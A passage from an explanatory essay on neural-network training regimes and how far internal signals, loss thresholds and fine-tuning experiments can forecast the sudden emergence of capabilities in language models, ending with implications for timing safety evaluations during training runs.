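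so extending the weights and extending the outputs must give the same predictions. Wang and colleagues extrapolated both, but they report the results as separate benchmark scores. Comparing the two sets of predictions token by token would show whether the output is linear along the path.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives a reason to expect some change in the kernel. He splits the kernel into a part that depends on the similarity of the final features and a part that also involves the output layer. In two models of about 3 billion weights, the features of different texts were quite similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. The first part therefore tends to raise a rewarded token's probability in unrelated contexts as well, which makes the model more confident without teaching it much. Tomihari argues that effective learning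 relies on the second part. He found that the output layer approached its final weights sooner than the other layers, but he scaled each layer's movement to its own total, so the comparison shows when the layers changed but not how much.

### How a fixed kernel can produce a sudden gain

Even a perfectly lazy model could improve suddenly during reinforcement learning. The convexity argument requires a loss that is convex in the network's output, and expected reward does not meet that condition. The training data also change as the model improves, because the model learns from its own answers. Tomihari's formula for one update includes this dependence by averaging reward times kernel over those answers.

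Take a single problem that the model solves with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where the score z is linear in the weights and has a fixed kernel value of 1. Supervised training on the correct answer with cross-entropy moves the score at the rate dz/dt = 1 − p, which is largest when the model almost always fails. Training on expected reward gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p) and so dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

A model that rarely succeeds learns very slowly at first, because few of its answers earn a reward. Each gain makes successes more frequent, which speeds up the next gain. GRPO, the algorithm in most of Wang and colleagues' runs, weakens this effect but does not remove it, by dividing the reward signal by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The table shows the time each method needs to reach a success rate of one half.

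| Initial success rate | Supervised training | Expected reward | Reward divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 10.2 | 10,017 | 200 |

The climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 27 units of time with expected reward and 11 with the normalized version, whatever the initial rate. With expected reward, a model that starts at 0.1 percent spends about 1,000 units on a plateau before it makes that climb in 27, even though its features never change. Tomihari cites Razin and colleagues, who similarly find that the learning signal can vanish when rewards hardly vary.

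The normalized column is optimistic for very hard problems, because GRPO estimates the standard deviation from a small group of answers. With 16 answers per problem and a success rate p of 0.1 percent, about 98 percent of groups contain no correct answer and so provide no signal. The average update then shrinks in proportion to p again, which makes the plateau longer.

Training on easier problems can shorten it. Suppose the kernel between a hard problem and an easy one is 0.1, and the model solves the easy one half of the time. With expected reward, training on the easy problem moves the hard problem's score at a rate of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. If the model solves the hard problem 0.1 percent of the time, this is 25 times the rate from training on the hard problem alone. The average score over many problems also rises more smoothly than the score on any one of them if their initial success rates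 differ. In one of Wang and colleagues' ordinary runs, the average over four benchmarks rose gradually from 42.1 percent at step 200 to 43.5, 44.8 and 45.9 percent at steps 400, 800 and 1,200.

A sudden gain during reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that the features changed. To test whether they had to change, one could linearize the model at a checkpoint from the plateau and continue training the linearized version with the same rewards, using answers sampled from it. If it improved just as suddenly, feature learning would not be necessary for the gain. If it stayed on the plateau while the original model improved, the changing kernel would be the likely cause of the gain.

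## What the training regime implies for forecasting new capabilities

If a network trained with a fixed kernel, one could forecast before training began when it would acquire a capability. Given a set of test questions and their answers, one would compute the initial kernel, split the answers into its modes, and calculate how quickly training would reduce the error in each. For example, if a capability lies in a mode with eigenvalue λ, its squared error would halve by time 0.35/λ.

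If the capability lay in a single mode, a precise measurement of the early loss could replace the kernel in the forecast, because removing 90 percent of the squared error takes 229 times as long as removing the first 1 percent, whatever the eigenvalue.

This shortcut fails when features change. The earlier network of two multiplied weights is an example, with equal starting weights and a target of 1. The table compares two starting values for the product of the weights.

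| Starting product | Fall in the loss by time 1 | Kernel at time 0 | Kernel at time 1 | Time at which the product is half-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.13% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 |

At time 1, both loss curves look flat to someone who can measure the loss only to within 1 percent, although one network's loss will take twice as long to drop as the other's. The kernel's growth, however, predicts both times. The kernel grows 7.4-fold per unit of time in both networks, and extrapolating that growth to its final size of 2 gives the correct times of 4.6 and 9.2.

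So when features change, the learning curve before onset may be almost useless for predicting when a capability will appear, while a quantity inside the network predicts it well. But the forecaster has to know which quantity to track and how large it must become before the capability works, which is obvious in a network with two weights but not in a language model.

### From one run to a series of models

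This reasoning is weakest when it moves from one training run to a series of models. The theories describe how a single network changes during training, while a forecast about language models usually compares finished models that differ in size, data and training method. As models grow, they can improve smoothly or in steps, whether or not they learn features. We therefore can't predict how sharply the next language model will improve on the last just from knowing that language models learn features.

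Applying a theory of a single training run to a series of models requires evidence that larger models pass through the same stages as smaller ones, in the same order and at corresponding points. Most studies of internal signals test only whether the signal gives a warning within one run.

### Progress measures

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network to predict the parity of k relevant bits among n random ones. A guess based on the wrong set of bits is right only half the time, even if most of those bits are relevant. The networks trained on fresh examples with up to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. Most of the training curves showed no visible progress for a long time, then a rapid fall in error. Two wide networks with polynomial activations had no plateau.

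Barak and colleagues show that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start, so training strengthens them steadily while the error stays near 50 percent. If training searched at random until it hit the right bits, some runs would succeed early by chance, but none did in a million trials.

In these experiments, the time at which the loss dropped depended mostly on the initial weights. Runs with the same initial weights but different training examples finished at similar times. The timing is therefore largely determined before training begins, although it can't be predicted from the loss. Extrapolating from easier versions of the task is risky, because the time to learn grew as a power of the task size n for small n, then faster for larger n. A forecast based on the small cases would have been too early.

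Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known internal measures in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out how the trained network computes the answer. It maps each number to an angle on a circle and adds the angles using trigonometric identities, at five different frequencies. Removing those frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others lowered the loss by 70 percent.

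This gives two measures. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies in the output, so it falls as the general method forms. Excluded loss is the training loss without those frequencies in the output, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers. In the main run, the network memorized its training set by about epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only after epoch 9,400.

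Nobody could have issued this apparent very early warning at the time, because each run settles on its own frequencies, and finding them requires analysing the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends both measures to a wider family of algebraic tasks, where restricted loss again started falling before the network generalized. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

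The early warning also fails on some tasks. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers are both even or both odd. In four runs with plateaus thousands of epochs long, restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. The size of the weights gave no useful warning either. It fell during the plateau in the modular-addition transformer, but in these networks it stayed within about 4 percent of its value at the start of the plateau.

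Lin and Wang found an earlier change by raising or lowering the weight decay for 500 epochs, restoring it, and recording how much sooner or later the network generalized. Early in the plateau, the effect had no stable relation to the size of the change in weight decay. In one example run, the relation became stable around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, with more weight decay bringing generalization forward and less delaying it. The undisturbed network reached 95 percent test accuracy only at about epoch 9,600. The same pattern appeared on sparse parity and modular addition.

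This helps us understand how grokking works, but we can't use it to forecast grokking, because we can measure the effect only after each disturbed copy generalizes. The example run alone needed 3,310 copies. The main analysis also includes only runs that generalized. Of 1,000 initial runs on the main task, 177 reached 95 percent test accuracy by the end of training, and the analysis covers 30 of those. A forecaster watching a new run would first want to know whether it will generalize at all.

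### The kernel's spectrum as a signal

The tangent kernel is a natural candidate for a signal that doesn't require reverse-engineering the whole network. In the theory of silent alignment, it aligns with the task before the loss falls. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) computed the kernel from the current weights of small networks during and after training, and compared its leading modes with features known from earlier work.

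In a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 29, the final kernel had two blocks of 56 large eigenvalues, each followed by a sharp drop. The first block matched waves in the two separate input numbers, and did so even before training because the input format gives the kernel this structure. The second block matched waves in the sum and difference of the numbers, which are the features needed to compute the answer. The second block's overlap with the sum waves was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions.

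That overlap rose smoothly during training and fastest around epoch 75, when test accuracy also began to jump. A one-layer transformer behaved similarly. So the fastest change in the kernel coincided with the transition and would have given little advance notice. Measuring the overlap also requires knowing the sum waves beforehand. The structure present before training is more promising in one respect, because it gives some indication of which features a network will use, but it can't be used to predict when the network will start using them.

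Lin also examined Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights, though only after training. The kernel's modes identified 13 of 14 grammatical features, such as nouns and past-tense verbs, better than a standard analysis of the activations did. This shows that the spectrum of a real language model contains recognizable features. Lin leaves monitoring during training to future work, so it is still untested whether these features appear in the spectrum before the model can use them.

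### More feature change does not mean better generalization

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, give good reasons to doubt that raising an alarm whenever the kernel changes a lot could replace naming the features in advance. They separate the amount of feature change from its usefulness, which they measure by how much lower the network's test error is than that of its initial kernel.

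When a convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10, its kernel changed by similar amounts with correct labels and with shuffled ones. Shuffled labels leave nothing general to learn, so an alarm based on the amount of kernel change would have gone off for a network that was only memorizing.

In a second experiment, the support for using kernel change as an alarm depended on the scale of the network's output. On an artificial task built up from simple to complex terms, the kernel changed more with correct labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. When the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference vanished, although the test error hardly changed.

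Göring and colleagues also tested measures based on hidden activations and on how neurons share features, with mostly similar results. These experiments don't rule out measures that compare the kernel with a specific target, as Lin's does, but they mean that an alarm for capabilities nobody has thought of can't rely on the size of the change alone.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Another approach is to compare separately trained models on a single scale. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose pretraining loss as that scale. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 benchmarks, models with equal loss scored about equally, whether they had reached that loss with more weights or more data.

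Eight benchmarks improved steadily from the start. The other four stayed near the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions; its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval; and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the two exam benchmarks, the probability assigned to the correct answer showed the same threshold, so the threshold was not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

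*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a later check on small models that learn to recall and continue number sequences. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes acquired them at about the same loss. On one measure, the smallest model acquired them at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

Generalizing from one run to many models requires this kind of evidence. If ability depends only on loss, a checkpoint from halfway through a long run can stand in for a finished smaller model. However, loss values are not directly comparable between models with different training text or tokenizers (the rules that split text into units), and Du and colleagues examined only models with similar architectures.

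A capability can also have a loss threshold when features are fixed, so a threshold is not evidence that features changed. In the earlier power-law example of a fixed kernel, the total loss falls only by a factor of about 2.2 while the squared error of a single mode falls from 90 to 10 percent of its initial value. A capability that depends on this mode therefore stays nearly flat until the total loss approaches a certain level, and then improves quickly.

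Forecasting with a loss threshold also requires knowing where the threshold is. Du and colleagues found theirs using models that had already crossed it, and they conclude that one can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

### Bringing the onset forward by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial solution to this problem. A model that scores at chance when given a few examples in its prompt may score above chance after fine-tuning on the task. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models can score above chance. Researchers can measure how this threshold shifts with the amount of data, then extrapolate to estimate how capable a model must be to score above chance without fine-tuning.

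They describe performance as a flat line that bends upwards once the pretraining loss L falls below an onset value E:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

The onset depends on the number D of fine-tuning examples as

E(D) = k (log D)^a + C.

The constants A, B, C, k and a come from fitting many fine-tuned checkpoints at once. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt then gives the forecast.

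The researchers tested the formula on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available language models. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight model, which scored at or near chance on all four benchmarks, and checked its forecasts against the models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true onset on all four benchmarks. A nat is the unit of the loss, and lowering the loss by 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 10 percent more probability on (geometric) average. The researchers then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

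| Benchmark | Compute at onset, relative to the most compute used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

This is the strongest forecasting result of the group, because the models that confirmed the forecasts were not used to make them. It is still modest. The GSM8K figure is based on the earliest successful forecast, even though a forecast made with somewhat more compute narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues contrast their lead of up to about four times with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for capabilities that had already begun to improve.

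The method also produced a forecast that nobody has tested. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16 percent. The forecast is that models will start to solve these problems at a loss 0.15 nats lower, which corresponds to about 325 billion weights with the same training data, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. Near that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would change the forecast size by a factor of roughly two to three.

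Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that pretraining would eventually make, or it might expose an ability the model already has. Where fine-tuning is lazy, its success measures how well the pretrained kernel fits the task, so the method would track how kernel-task alignment improves across checkpoints. Computing the kernels of the same checkpoints would test this explanation. Whatever the explanation, forecasters have to name the capability and collect training examples for it, often a few hundred. That may not work well for an agent that has to combine many skills.

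### Variation between random seeds

These forecasts assume that a given amount of training produces a given ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) questions this by training hundreds of copies of small transformers from different random seeds. The copies learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some copies trained from different random seeds adding the longer numbers well and others failing. The share of successful copies increased gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped. The curves for some individual seeds also jumped, while others were nearly straight. The clusters also appeared when a continuous measure of loss replaced accuracy.

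One change really was abrupt. No copy of the model succeeded below a minimum size, and a cluster of successes appeared as soon as size passed that minimum. Most copies succeeded only at much larger sizes, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

The experiment with language models is less direct because training many from scratch costs too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training 80 versions on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10 percent MMLU questions, the smaller model's results split into two clusters. Versions in one cluster scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while those in the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing.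 All versions of the larger model scored about 25 percent or more. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a version learned the answer format, and results might vary less or more between full pretraining runs.

If real capabilities behave this way, forecasts should be stated as probabilities. If 30 percent of training runs at some scale would produce a dangerous skill, there is a 34 percent chance that none of three independent runs would produce it. Not seeing the skill in three runs would therefore be weak evidence that the scale is safe.

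The variation between random seeds is also evidence about the training regime. In the infinitely wide lazy limit, every seed gives the same kernel, so networks trained on the same data would end up with nearly the same abilities. Two distinct clusters of networks are hard to reconcile with that limit, although narrow lazy networks could vary because their initial kernels differ.

### The trends of 2026

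Frontier models seem to have improved smoothly overall in recent years, but suddenly in some individual capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave a rate of about 15 points a year.

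Progress looked very different on ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI in unfamiliar interactive environments that humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* that the best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.5 percent. In July, its report *Claude Opus 5* gave a score of 30.2 percent for that Anthropic model. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave a score of 62.7 percent for OpenAI's model on the standard setup, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons.

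The two trends are compatible because one benchmark can't move an index of many benchmarks very far, and the others rise at other times. Part of the jump also comes from the percentage scale. The natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), was about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September. It rose by roughly one unit a month in both intervals, so steady progress on that scale would produce the same three scores. Three scores are too few to establish such a trend, but they can be explained without a sudden change in the models.

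They are even weaker evidence of a feature-learning transition. The scores come from different finished models, built by two companies with different data and methods, and nobody tracked the features of one network through the rise. The software around a model also affects its score. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a setup that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, a gain of 37 points without any change in the weights.

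### Using the regime in safety planning

The best reason to consider the training regime is to avoid false reassurance. If the convexity theorem applied to the loss on some dangerous task, a developer could wait for visible progress before preparing safeguards. That guarantee doesn't hold under feature learning, which is a reason to test models at intermediate checkpoints and keep the weights for later analysis.

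The linearization test suggested for reinforcement learning would also give a useful baseline during pretraining. Once the model improves much faster than its linearized copy, extrapolations from the earlier kernel are no longer reliable.

The argument against using the training regime to forecast capabilities is that it hardly distinguishes abilities that will improve steadily from those that will appear suddenly. Large language models probably all learn features during pretraining, yet some of their abilities improve steadily and others stay at chance for a long time. A property that all the models share can't explain that difference. The richness γ might explain more, but nobody has measured it for these models. Fixed features don't rule out sudden gains either, since reinforcement learning with a fixed kernel can produce a plateau followed by a sudden gain.

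Every method described here, including the calculation for a fixed kernel, requires naming a capability in advance, so none of them would predict an ability that no one had thought to test. For abilities that people do have in mind, fine-tuning has a better forecasting record than any measure of the training regime, and it doesn't require knowing the regime.

It would therefore be a mistake to relax safeguards because a model seems lazy, or to predict a jump because it learns features. It is safer to plan around how far ahead forecasts have been shown to work. Suppose a new training run will use ten times the compute of the last one, and forecasts work only up to 1.9 times the compute already used, as they did on the hardest benchmark to predict. Covering the whole run would take four forecasts, one before it starts and three at checkpoints during it, each early enough to leave time to act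 on the result.
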